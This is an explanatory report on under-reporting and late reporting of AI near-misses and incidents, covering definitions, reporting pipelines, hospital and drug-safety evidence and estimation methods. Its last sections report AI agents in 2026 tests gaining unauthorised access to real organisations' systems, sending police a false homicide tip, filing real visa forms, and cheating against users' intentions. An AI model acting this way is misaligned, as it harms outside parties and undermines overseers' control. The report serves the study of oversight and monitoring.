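# Why AI near-misses and failures go unreported or are reported late

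## What a near-miss is and how a report reaches a decision-maker

An AI near-miss is an event in which an AI system could have caused harm but did not, either through luck or because someone stepped in. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East based on an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation when they found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

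The event became public on 18 September 2026, when Lillis and Cohen described it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Their account relies on four anonymous sources. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

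Under-reporting is the gap between the events that occurred and those recorded in a given reporting system. Reporting delay is the time between an event and when a named recipient learns of it. The recipient must be named because the delay can differ from one recipient to another. In the ship case, the officials who could stop the boarding learned of the error in time, but the public learned of it some three to six months later.

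### Incident, near-miss, hazard, serious incident

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their own working definition covers both events that caused harm and events that could have caused it but did not. The OECD's definitions, written by Perset and Aranda (2024) in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, reserve "AI incident" for actual harm: damage to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Under these definitions, an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is an AI hazard, a category that includes near-misses.

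The OECD defines a serious AI incident as one that involves a death, serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or comparably grave damage to rights, property or the environment. A serious AI hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to one of these harms.

Wei and Heim use "hazard" differently, to mean a condition of the system that comes first in a sequence. When the system interacts with the outside world, the hazard becomes a situation, which can lead to either a near-miss or a harm event. On this reading, the hazard in the ship case was a chatbot's capacity to misidentify materials, the situation was an analyst relying on the chatbot in wartime, and the near-miss was the preparation to board. A clash at sea would have been the harm event.

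*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares databases and laws and finds that their definitions of an incident also vary. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which volunteers submit news articles and other documents, accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event". AIAAIC, a similar repository, accepts potential harm too, but its definition covers only an event that "becomes public", which excludes any failure that a company keeps to itself. Most legal definitions are narrower and tied to harm that has actually occurred.

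The ship case is an incident under Wei and Heim's definition but a serious hazard under the OECD's, so it adds to one count of AI incidents but not the other. From here on, "incident" means an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and "near-miss" means an event that could have caused harm but did not.

### Why near-misses matter

Near-misses happen more often than accidents and can have the same causes. An organisation that learned only from accidents would have few cases to study, and each would already have done harm. A near-miss can also show which defence worked. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive-care units in India, recommends analysing near-misses partly to discover why no harm followed. In the ship case, the most useful details in a report would be how officials caught the chatbot's error and how close they were to the boarding when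 they did.

Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, made the case for AI near-miss reporting in 2023. Shrishak argued that catalogues of AI incidents draw on media reports, and that recording harm after it happens does not prevent it. Shrishak proposed aviation as a model because its near-miss reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. Confidential means that the recipient knows who made the report but does not reveal their identity. The non-punitive approach is related to a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes penalties for people who report promptly and in good faith. Three years later, Sidhu and colleagues still found no widely adopted near-miss surveillance for AI, although mature high-risk industries formally use it to detect problems.

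Much of the older thinking about near-misses goes back to the accident triangle, which Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of industrial safety, proposed in 1931. Heinrich concluded that for every accident with a major injury, there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Later versions put an even larger number of near-misses at the base. Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* explains the idea with a trip hazard that nobody removes. Many people stumble, a few bruise or sprain something, and one person breaks a limb, which removing the hazard after the first stumble would have prevented.

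The ratio has weak foundations. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, looked for the research behind it and could not find it. Even a co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book had had to rely on the earlier editions. According to the intensive-care guidelines, what people came to call a law was only an estimate, and it was not tested empirically until more than thirty years later, when Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents.

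A more important criticism is that minor and major accidents may have different causes. Manuele calls it a myth that reducing the number of accidents reduces severe injuries in the same proportion. In *Triangular fallacy*, Marriott goes further and sees "few, if any, causal links" between minor and major accidents, so that work on the minor ones draws attention away from the dangerous ones. A factory can eliminate every slip on its stairs without making an explosion less likely. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) reports the triangular pattern in most countries' statistics, but this does not establish a causal link. The pattern would appear even if minor and major accidents had nothing in common, as long as minor ones were more frequent.

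The triangle still has defenders, and many industries act on a version of it. Bob LoMastro, a safety trainer interviewed in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, thinks critics take Heinrich too literally and miss the big picture. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* notes that Britain's railways, German industry and Australian mining analyse near-misses to find operator errors and system deficiencies.

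The criticism is sound when applied to counting small events to predict large ones, but much less so when applied to studying a near-miss that differed from a disaster only in its last step. Every cause of the boarding was already in place when officials stopped it. We could learn little about that risk from a thousand cases of a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a shop, though these are also AI errors and far more common. A near-miss is worth reporting because of the harm it could have led to and the mechanism it shares with that harm, both of which are harder to see than an injury.

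### The path of a report

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six successive filters that an event must pass through to enter a public incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm (detection) and must recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). A record must be created and survive (recording). The record must reach a person who reports it (disclosure), the database must pick up the report (capture), and the event must fit the database's definition (scope).

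The steps Mengesha and colleagues list describe how outsiders learn of an event. Most of the people who can act quickly on a failure are insiders, and for them escalation also matters, meaning that someone has to pass the signal up. Mengesha and colleagues do not list escalation separately. Adding it gives five steps in the reporting path within and out of an organisation.

1. Noticing. A person or an automated monitor registers that something went wrong.
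2. Attribution. Someone establishes that an AI system was involved, which system it was, and what part it played.
3. Recording. Someone writes the event down, and the record lasts long enough for others to use it.
4. Escalation. The signal passes from the people who first saw it to people with authority to stop or change the activity.
5. Disclosure. The organisation, or someone in it, tells a regulator, another company or the public.

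Capture and scope come after these five and depend on the system that receives the report. A regulator whose rules cover only harm that has already happened may have no use for a near-miss report, however well the company documented the event.

Near-misses are harder to catch at the first step, detection. Mengesha and colleagues define detection in terms of harm that occurs and is detectable, and a near-miss causes no harm. There is no injured person to complain and often no damage to repair. Automated monitoring only partly makes up for this, even when something has visibly broken. In one study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, humans rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

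The decision-maker depends on what needs to be decided. A team lead can withdraw a faulty feature or restrict what a model may do. An executive can halt a product, and a board can ask the executive why it was still running. A regulator may be able to require changes at many companies at once. Another developer can check its own models for the same fault, which may be the easiest form of prevention, but only if the fault has been disclosed.

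The people who hold the evidence may also work for different organisations. The developer builds the AI model and the deployer puts it to use. When these are separate companies, the deployer's staff may notice a failure that only the developer can fix. Sidhu and colleagues add that partner companies and cloud providers may also hold signals of the same incident, and conclude that no single actor can see them all.

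A single path is therefore a simplification, because a customer's complaint, an engineer's alert and a journalist's call can all concern the same event. Wei and Heim report that in aviation, at least ten other systems supplement the main one for reporting collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Extra routes make it more likely that a decision-maker learns of an event, but each route has its own version of the steps.

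### Shares multiply, delays add

Two formulas describe the path. The share of events that arrives is the product of the shares that pass each step:

share arriving = noticed × attributed × recorded × passed up × disclosed

Each share is a percentage of the events that passed the previous step. For example, an attribution share of 70% means 70% of the events that somebody noticed, not 70% of all events. Because the shares are defined this way, the formula is exact even if the steps are not independent.

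In an invented example, an organisation's AI systems produce 1,000 near-misses in a year. Staff and monitors notice 60% of them (600). Staff attribute 70% of those to an AI system (420) and record half of these (210). They pass 40% of the records up to someone with authority (84), and the organisation discloses a quarter of those (21). Executives therefore hear of 8.4% of the near-misses and outsiders of 2.1%, even though every step passes on at least a quarter of what reaches it and three of the five pass on at least half.

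Doubling any one share doubles the final number. If the organisation recorded every event it had attributed, instead of half, 42 would reach the outside world. Disclosing half of what reached executives, instead of a quarter, would have the same effect. The shares for noticing and attribution can't double without exceeding 100%. Perfect noticing would raise the total only to 35, even though the organisation loses the most events, 400, at that step, because the later steps would still remove most of the extra events it noticed. Raising each of the five shares by a tenth of its value would help about as much as perfect noticing, bringing the total to about 34.

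This assumes that the other shares stay the same, but they may not. Suppose the organisation doubles the number of events it records from 210 to 420 but gives nobody extra time to read the records. If the share passed to executives then falls from 40% to 20%, executives still see 84 events and outsiders still see 21.

Delays behave differently, because they add:

total delay = time to notice + time to attribute + time to record + time to pass up + time to disclose

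Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an event takes ten days to notice, five to attribute, one to record, fourteen to pass up to an executive and thirty to disclose to a regulator. The executive hears of it after 30 days and the regulator after 60. Halving the time to record saves half a day, while halving the time to disclose saves fifteen days. A deadline that applies only to disclosure can shorten only the last stage, so the executive would still hear of the event after 30 days.

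The average reporting delay can also mislead, because it leaves out the worst failures, which are the events that decision-makers never hear about. It can even rise when reporting improves. For example, a retrospective review searches stored records for incidents that people missed when they happened. This adds events that took months to notice, which raises the average.

### Which events arrive

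The 21 disclosed events are almost certainly not a random sample of the 1,000, so an outsider can't use them to learn what a typical near-miss looks like. Mengesha and colleagues list biases of visibility, detection, incentives to disclose, media interest, geography, language and the victim's voice, which operate across the filters and "compound multiplicatively". The events most likely to end up in a database are sudden, dramatic and plainly caused by AI, with a vocal, English-speaking individual as the victim. They rank slow, diffuse harm as the least likely to be recorded, such as when a credit-scoring model penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language, and its owner eventually replaces it without anyone having identified the pattern.

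The invented example shows how strong the compounding can be if we split the 1,000 near-misses into 200 conspicuous and 800 quiet ones and keep the totals at every step as before.

| Step | All near-misses | Conspicuous | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurred | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Noticed | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| Attributed | 420 | 180 | 240 |
| Recorded | 210 | 126 | 84 |
| Passed up | 84 | 63 | 21 |
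| Disclosed | 21 | 18 | 3 |

A conspicuous event is at most twice as likely as a quiet one to get through any single step, but it is 24 times as likely to get through all of them. Conspicuous events make up a fifth of all events and six sevenths of the 21 cases disclosed to outsiders, so a regulator who set priorities by the disclosed cases would have the proportions nearly reversed. An executive who sees 84 cases has a somewhat more accurate picture, but three quarters of those cases are conspicuous too.

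Trends in the counts are also hard to interpret. If the organisation's disclosure share doubled next year, its published total would rise from 21 to 42 even if its systems behaved the same way. The total would also double if customers used the systems twice as much. Mengesha and colleagues therefore separate three things that a raw count combines: how readily people report, how often harm occurs per use, and exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur. In their test case, they estimated that US chatbot conversations in which the system encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Exposure, the number of conversations in which users raised the subject, tripled over the same period, so the rate of harm fell even though the total rose. To estimate how many events were never counted, researchers need other methods, which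 compare independent sources or search old records.

Near-misses appear to be underrepresented in the largest public collection, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers its cases from news articles. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026. The hazard category includes near-misses and many looser risks, so it should be the larger of the two if near-misses outnumber accidents in AI as they do in other industries. The comparison is rough, because the categories don't exactly match those in Heinrich's triangle and the monitor's filters also let through general stories about potential vulnerabilities. Still, the most likely explanation for the smaller number of hazards is that journalists write mostly about harm that has happened. A near-miss seldom leaves a victim to interview or a lawsuit to cite, and the story of the Chinese ship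 came out through four people who were willing to talk to CNN.

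## How much goes unreported, and how anyone can tell

A reporting system has no record of the events it missed, so counting its reports more carefully won't show how many there were. Researchers need other evidence. They can search the underlying records for missed events, compare the system with another list of the same kind of event, or use past reporting delays to estimate how many recent reports have yet to arrive. Most of the solid figures come from medicine, where patients have long written records whether or not anyone reports that something went wrong.

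### Searching the records again

In an independent record review, outsiders take a sample of cases, search the full files for harm and then check how much of it reached the reporting system. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this nationally in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). It began with 780 randomly chosen patients of Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans, who had left hospital in October 2008. Physicians read the 420 cases that looked suspicious after a first screening and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed the patient. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40 and missed the other 253 (86%).

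Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death. Reporting depended more on the kind of event than on its severity. Staff had reported every fall, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at a single moment, and hospitals specifically teach staff to report it.

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) reported an even larger gap in a *Health Affairs* article on the Global Trigger Tool. With this method, two or three reviewers search a patient's chart for clues that often accompany harm, such as an order for an antidote, and follow up each clue. The sample was 795 patients chosen at random from three large hospitals in October 2004, according to KFF Health News' *Study: Hospital Adverse-Event Figures Exceed Previous Estimates*. According to results printed in American Medical News (2011), the tool detected 354 harmful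 events, a set of safety indicators detected 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems detected 4. The voluntary reports included no deaths and no cases that had required life-saving treatment. They amount to about 1% of everything the three methods found, though three hospitals can't represent a whole country.

When HHS OIG repeated its own study with patients from October 2018, hospitals did better but still missed 49% of harm events, according to *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). Some of the improvement may come from a broader definition, because the new study explicitly counted "other surveillance systems" as well. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that record reviews had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring 40%. So hospitals may have become better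 at finding harm without staff becoming more willing to report it. The hospitals had demonstrably captured 94 of the 266 events, or 35%. HHS OIG couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16%, so the true share missed is between 49% and 65%.

Hospitals reported far fewer events to outside bodies than they captured themselves. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and that they had reported 5 of those. They had reported another 7 voluntarily. That makes 12 known outside reports for 266 harmful events, or 4.5%, although HHS OIG did not count reports to patient safety organisations, which the law keeps confidential. Even obvious events can go unreported. A September 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes had failed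 to report 43% of the falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital.

Drug safety systems miss about as much as the hospitals in the earlier studies did. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for side effects and compared what they found with the reports that reached an official scheme. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

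All these percentages rely on the reviewers' count being correct. It can be too low, because a file contains only what somebody wrote down. A nurse who catches a wrong dose before giving it may leave nothing in the chart, so record review is a poor way to find near-misses. Reviewers may also count events that staff would not regard as reportable. HHS OIG included expected side effects and harm that nobody could have prevented, and hospital administrators thought that staff in the 2012 study had probably not seen 62% of all events as reportable. The remaining 38% includes the 14% that the systems captured, so staff still failed to report nearly two thirds of what they would normally report. In the later study, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and definitions varied so widely that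 one hospital might require a report where another did not.

### Two lists and their overlap

When nobody can search the full records but two incomplete lists of the same events exist, capture-recapture uses the overlap between the lists to estimate the total. Biologists use this method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose one list has 60 events and another has 50, and 15 events are on both. The second list contains 15 of the 60 events on the first, which is a quarter. If it also contains a quarter of events in general, its 50 events are a quarter of the total, which must then be 200. As a formula:

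N = n1 × n2 / m = 60 × 50 / 15 = 200

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of events on both, and N is the estimated total. Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different events, so the formula implies that 105 are on neither.

This works only if both lists cover the same period and the same kind of event, and if entries for the same event can be reliably matched. Most importantly, being on one list must not make an event more likely to be on the other. If the compilers of the second list read the first, or both read the same newspapers, the overlap m grows, and because the estimate divides by m, it comes out too low.

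This happens even when the compilers work independently, as long as some events are easier to find than others. Suppose again that there are 200 events, of which 50 are conspicuous and 150 are quiet, and that both compilers are much better at finding the conspicuous ones.

| | Events | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 40 | 35 | 28 |
| Quiet | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
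| All | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

The lists are as long as before, but the formula now gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, half the true number. Together the lists contain 80 different events, so a researcher would conclude that only 20 are missing, when 120 are.

In principle, applying the formula to each group separately fixes the problem, giving 40 × 35 / 28 = 50 for the first group and 20 × 15 / 2 = 150 for the quiet one. But the researcher has to know which features make an event quiet, and the estimate for the quiet group depends on just two shared events. One more by chance would lower it to 100, and one fewer would raise it to 300. Neither estimate includes events that have no chance of getting on either list.

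The estimate can also be too high. If two entries describe the same event and nobody notices, m is too small. The same happens when cases on one list tend to be missing from the other, as when a confidential settlement puts a case in an insurer's files and keeps it out of the press. If the lists don't overlap, m is zero and the formula gives no estimate. The hospital data of Classen and colleagues may be an example. California Healthline's *Hospital Errors 10 Times Higher Than Previously Estimated, Study Finds* gives a total of 393 events for the three methods, which is the sum of 354, 35 and 4. Either no two methods found the same event, or the total counts some events twice. In the first case, the methods were detecting quite different kinds of harm, and there could have been many more events that none of them found.

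### Reports still on their way

The newest part of any incident count is too low simply because some reports haven't arrived yet. Suppose that 20 reportable events happen every month. A fifth of the reports arrive in the same month, half by the end of the next, 80% by the end of the one after that, 95% a month later and the rest a month after that. Someone who counts on 30 June will see this:

| Month | Events | Share reported by 30 June | Count on 30 June | Corrected count |
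|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| February | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| March | 20 | 95% | 19 | 19 / 0.95 = 20 |
| April | 20 | 80% | 16 | 16 / 0.80 = 20 |
| May | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 / 0.50 = 20 |
| June | 20 | 20% | 4 | 4 / 0.20 = 20 |

Incidents seem to have fallen by 80% since February, but the actual number hasn't changed. Many reports of recent incidents just haven't arrived yet. To correct for this delay, each month's count is divided by the share of its reports that would normally have arrived by the time of the count, a method epidemiologists call nowcasting.

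Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adjusted incident counts from the AI Incident Database for reporting delays. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7% were in the database within four months. They therefore scaled up the counts for the last four months, multiplying the most recent month's count by as much as five. Autonomous vehicle incidents took much longer to enter the database, with an average delay of 170 days.

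Multiplying by five also magnifies random variation. If 6 reports had arrived in June instead of 4, the corrected count would have been 30 rather than 20. The method assumes that people report as quickly as they used to. If a new rule doubled the share of reports that arrived in the first month, the June count would be 8 and the corrected count 40, even though the number of incidents had not changed.

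More fundamentally, the correction adds only events that somebody will eventually report. The 97.7% is a share of the incidents already in the database, so it probably makes reporting look faster than it is. A deepfake fraud from 2024 that is first reported in 2029 can't be in the data yet, so its five-year delay isn't counted. Before 2019, delays of several years were common for deepfakes.

### Why a rising count is ambiguous

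Even a complete and up-to-date count of reports is still a product of the three quantities that Mengesha and colleagues separate:

reports = exposure × harm per use × share reported

Suppose a company receives 100 reports about its AI assistant one year and 180 the next. Use may have tripled while the assistant became half as likely to do harm and customers became 20% more likely to report it (3 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.8). Or use and customers' likelihood of reporting harm may have stayed the same while the assistant became 80% more likely to do harm. The company can't tell from the number of reports alone whether the assistant became safer or more dangerous. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators HHS OIG interviewed for the 2012 study mentioned this difficulty with their own data.

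*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a classic study by Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School, compared drug errors in eight units of two hospitals with a survey of how staff saw their unit and its nurse manager. Units with higher ratings for leadership and working relationships had more recorded errors. Edmondson attributed this to people in those units being more willing to talk about mistakes. A second researcher observed the units without knowing their error counts, and the findings fitted this explanation. Staff in some units discussed errors openly, while staff in others feared the consequences.

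This is good evidence that a low count can be a bad sign. It doesn't show that the better-led units made fewer errors than the others, or even no more, because nobody had an error count that didn't depend on the staff's openness. Eight units is also a very small sample, and a correlation among them can't establish that leadership caused the difference. The study does rule out using reported errors to rank units by safety. A partial check is to compare reports of minor events with outcomes that are hard to hide. If reports of wrong doses double while deaths from wrong doses stay the same, better reporting is a likelier explanation than more errors.

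Incident counts can also mislead when exposure to a technology changes. Deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database peaked at about 13 a month between February and September 2025. Abraham and colleagues compared them with the spread of deepfake software, which they measured by the stars that users had given to eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Relative to stars, the incident rate was close to its long-run average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the stars had simply accumulated faster than the incidents. Stars are a weak measure of exposure because a star is little more than a bookmark, but using them is better than not adjusting for exposure.

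### No such figure exists for AI

There is no credible estimate of the share of AI incidents that go unreported, either for AI as a whole or for chatbots or agents, mainly because there is no independent source to check reports against. Stored conversations could serve the same purpose as hospital charts. Companies can search their own, as Anthropic has done, but outsiders can't draw a random sample. The two best-known public databases are also a poor check on each other because both rely mainly on the news.

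The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit an incident after reading an article about it, rather than searching for cases. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most contributors submit only once, while a handful, led by current and former editors, have each submitted hundreds of reports. The database's contents therefore depend on what journalists cover and what a small group of people reads. Accounts from the companies involved could partly make up for this. The database's editors ask for them, but only 5.8% of new incidents have had a response since they began asking.

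The OECD's monitor, which has no such volunteers, takes clusters of articles from a news platform and uses a language model to sort them into incidents, hazards and everything else. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries, so an event can be counted again when a lawsuit or an anniversary brings it back into the news.

Both databases therefore have the bias that Mengesha and colleagues describe, toward sudden, dramatic, English-language stories over slow harm. Between these extremes are cases that people notice and record but that do not easily become public, such as discrimination that surfaces only through litigation, or terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet. A capture-recapture estimate from the two databases would almost certainly be too low, because everything that makes an event newsworthy increases its chance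 of being in both.

Autonomous vehicles offer the best available check on news-based data. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days, and penalizes those that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the news-based AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions to the state. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

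In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state's records dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, press coverage makes the suspension look like an increase in risk.

The database contained 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from California and elsewhere, while California alone had 793 collision reports. Even if all 75 were Californian collisions, they would amount to less than a tenth of the state's list. This comparison is about as close as anyone has come to an under-reporting rate for AI, but it doesn't provide one, because many collisions are minor scrapes that the database was never meant to include, and the state's list contains only what companies chose or felt obliged to report. The comparison also covers only one product in one state, in an industry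 with unusually strict rules.

### Estimating harm without counting incidents

Most AI harms have no equivalent of California's collision list. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating the total from whatever partial data exist, using the incident databases only as a lower bound. They first define who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, and give no estimate if the plausible values span more than a factor of a hundred.

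Mengesha and colleagues' main case study covers US chatbot conversations that encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The databases' totals varied widely depending on how one counted. In the AI Incident Database, a search with a language model found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two entries for 2024 were individual deaths. The twelve for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all of them from two entries that described general patterns instead of single events. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories, Mengesha and colleagues had one individual case left for 2024 and three for 2025.

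The estimate starts from OpenAI's October 2025 report that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this figure to all US chatbot users, whose number they put at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. That gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Adding up the months gave the totals of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024, or 60% of the relevant ones, and 4 million in 2025, or about a third.

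Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are rough. They ran simulations that allowed the harm estimates to be off by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of one and a half. The conclusion that use was growing while harm per use fell held in only 59% of the simulations. Harm per use rose in 10%, and the rest were inconclusive.

The estimate assumes a 60% failure rate for all of 2024 and the first seven months of 2025, so the entire fall in the rate comes from two later figures that OpenAI published about its own newer models. The estimate applies these figures to every other company's chatbots too. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so the failure rates may be too high for ordinary ones. The rise in exposure is better supported, since it follows mainly from the growth in users.

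We also can't get a reporting rate by dividing the two deaths in the database by 2.4 million conversations. The database figure counts deaths, while the estimate counts conversations with bad responses, most of which would never have become news stories. But the case study does give a sense of scale. If the estimate is even roughly right, this kind of failure is far too common and too private for anyone to measure by collecting reports one at a time.

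### Collections that state how they chose their cases

A collection can be useful without being representative if readers know how the cases got into it. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, is unusually clear about this in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps that clearly went against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where staff found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and picked the ones that seemed most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously.

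Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic described more incidents in enough detail for METR to include them, so the counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often. Ranking companies by these counts would make Anthropic look worse for disclosing more, much as ranking hospital units by recorded errors would have made Edmondson's better-led units look worse.

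The selection also affects METR's most reassuring finding, that no agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught every case. But the collection contains only incidents that somebody caught, and an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in it. METR warns that it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't notice.

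## Failures that nobody notices at the time

An AI failure that nobody notices when it happens can still be discovered later if the event leaves a record, someone keeps the record, a person or program searches it, and somebody reads the results and recognises the failure. The success rates multiply here too, so an organisation that manages 90%, 80%, 50% and 70% at these four stages discovers only about 25% of these failures.

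AI developers should be good at finding failures after the fact, because a language model produces text as it works and its developer can store all of it. Hospital reviewers, by comparison, depend on what busy staff wrote down. The stored record of a model's session, including its commands and their results, is called a transcript. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its transcripts several times and found records of serious incidents that had been stored for months.

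### Incidents in storage

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during testing. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin the first search until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident in its own tests. The review covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all such tests on the day the search began, after finding signs that models had been online when they should not have been, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The incidents consisted of six runs, or about one in every 23,500 reviewed.

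Anthropic had kept the records, and finding the incidents took about a day once someone looked, but nobody looked for three months. The company had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Sampling catches common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If the sample had been one transcript in twenty, it would have had a 5% chance of including a single-run incident and a 19% chance of including at least one run from the four-run incident. It would have missed all six runs 74% of the time.

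Nobody outside Anthropic raised the alarm either. Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected anything. In one incident, a public software registry's automated security system removed a file about an hour after the model published it. This protected later users, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review.

The July review also missed some of the transcripts it should have covered. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones, partly because there were so many transcripts and partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, staff came across another set of runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, which was older than the first three. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September.

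A week before that disclosure, Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, had asked Anthropic in a letter whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. This was a good question, because a count of examined runs like 141,006 sounds exhaustive even if the search left out runs that should have been examined.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity and others from training. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

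### The police tip and the visa forms

On 18 July, five days before the first review began, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. It was in an automated test in which it had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out several kinds of action, including destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. This removed the best chance that someone at the police department would ask who had sent it.

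Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to TechCrunch's reporting, which Bot Mutiny cites. The company told the police on 7 October according to TechCrunch, or on 8 October according to Anthropic. It disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases it considered much less severe than the break-ins.

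The discovery came nineteen days after Anthropic published the results of its wide scan. Either the run was not among the 481 million transcripts or the scan missed it. The scan could easily have missed it, because it searched for events like the four break-ins, and a model filling in a form on a public website looks much like one doing ordinary web browsing. "No other cases of similar severity" can be true even if the archive contains many smaller failures.

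Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice versions of the website failed to load, as Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. They submitted one in May and the other 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them when the applications were discovered, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The May application was close to an ideal near-miss because it did little or no harm and had the same cause as the later ones. If someone had noticed it and fixed the cause, the agents would not have submitted the August applications.

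The table gives a range of dates where the sources give only a month. The latest possible discovery date for the visa applications is 11 October, when Cross's article appeared.

| Event | Happened in 2026 | Discovered in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in found by the second search | January | August | 6 to 8 months |
| Earliest break-in found by the July review | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
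| Break-in by an internal research model | June, according to Casar | 24 July | 3 to 8 weeks |
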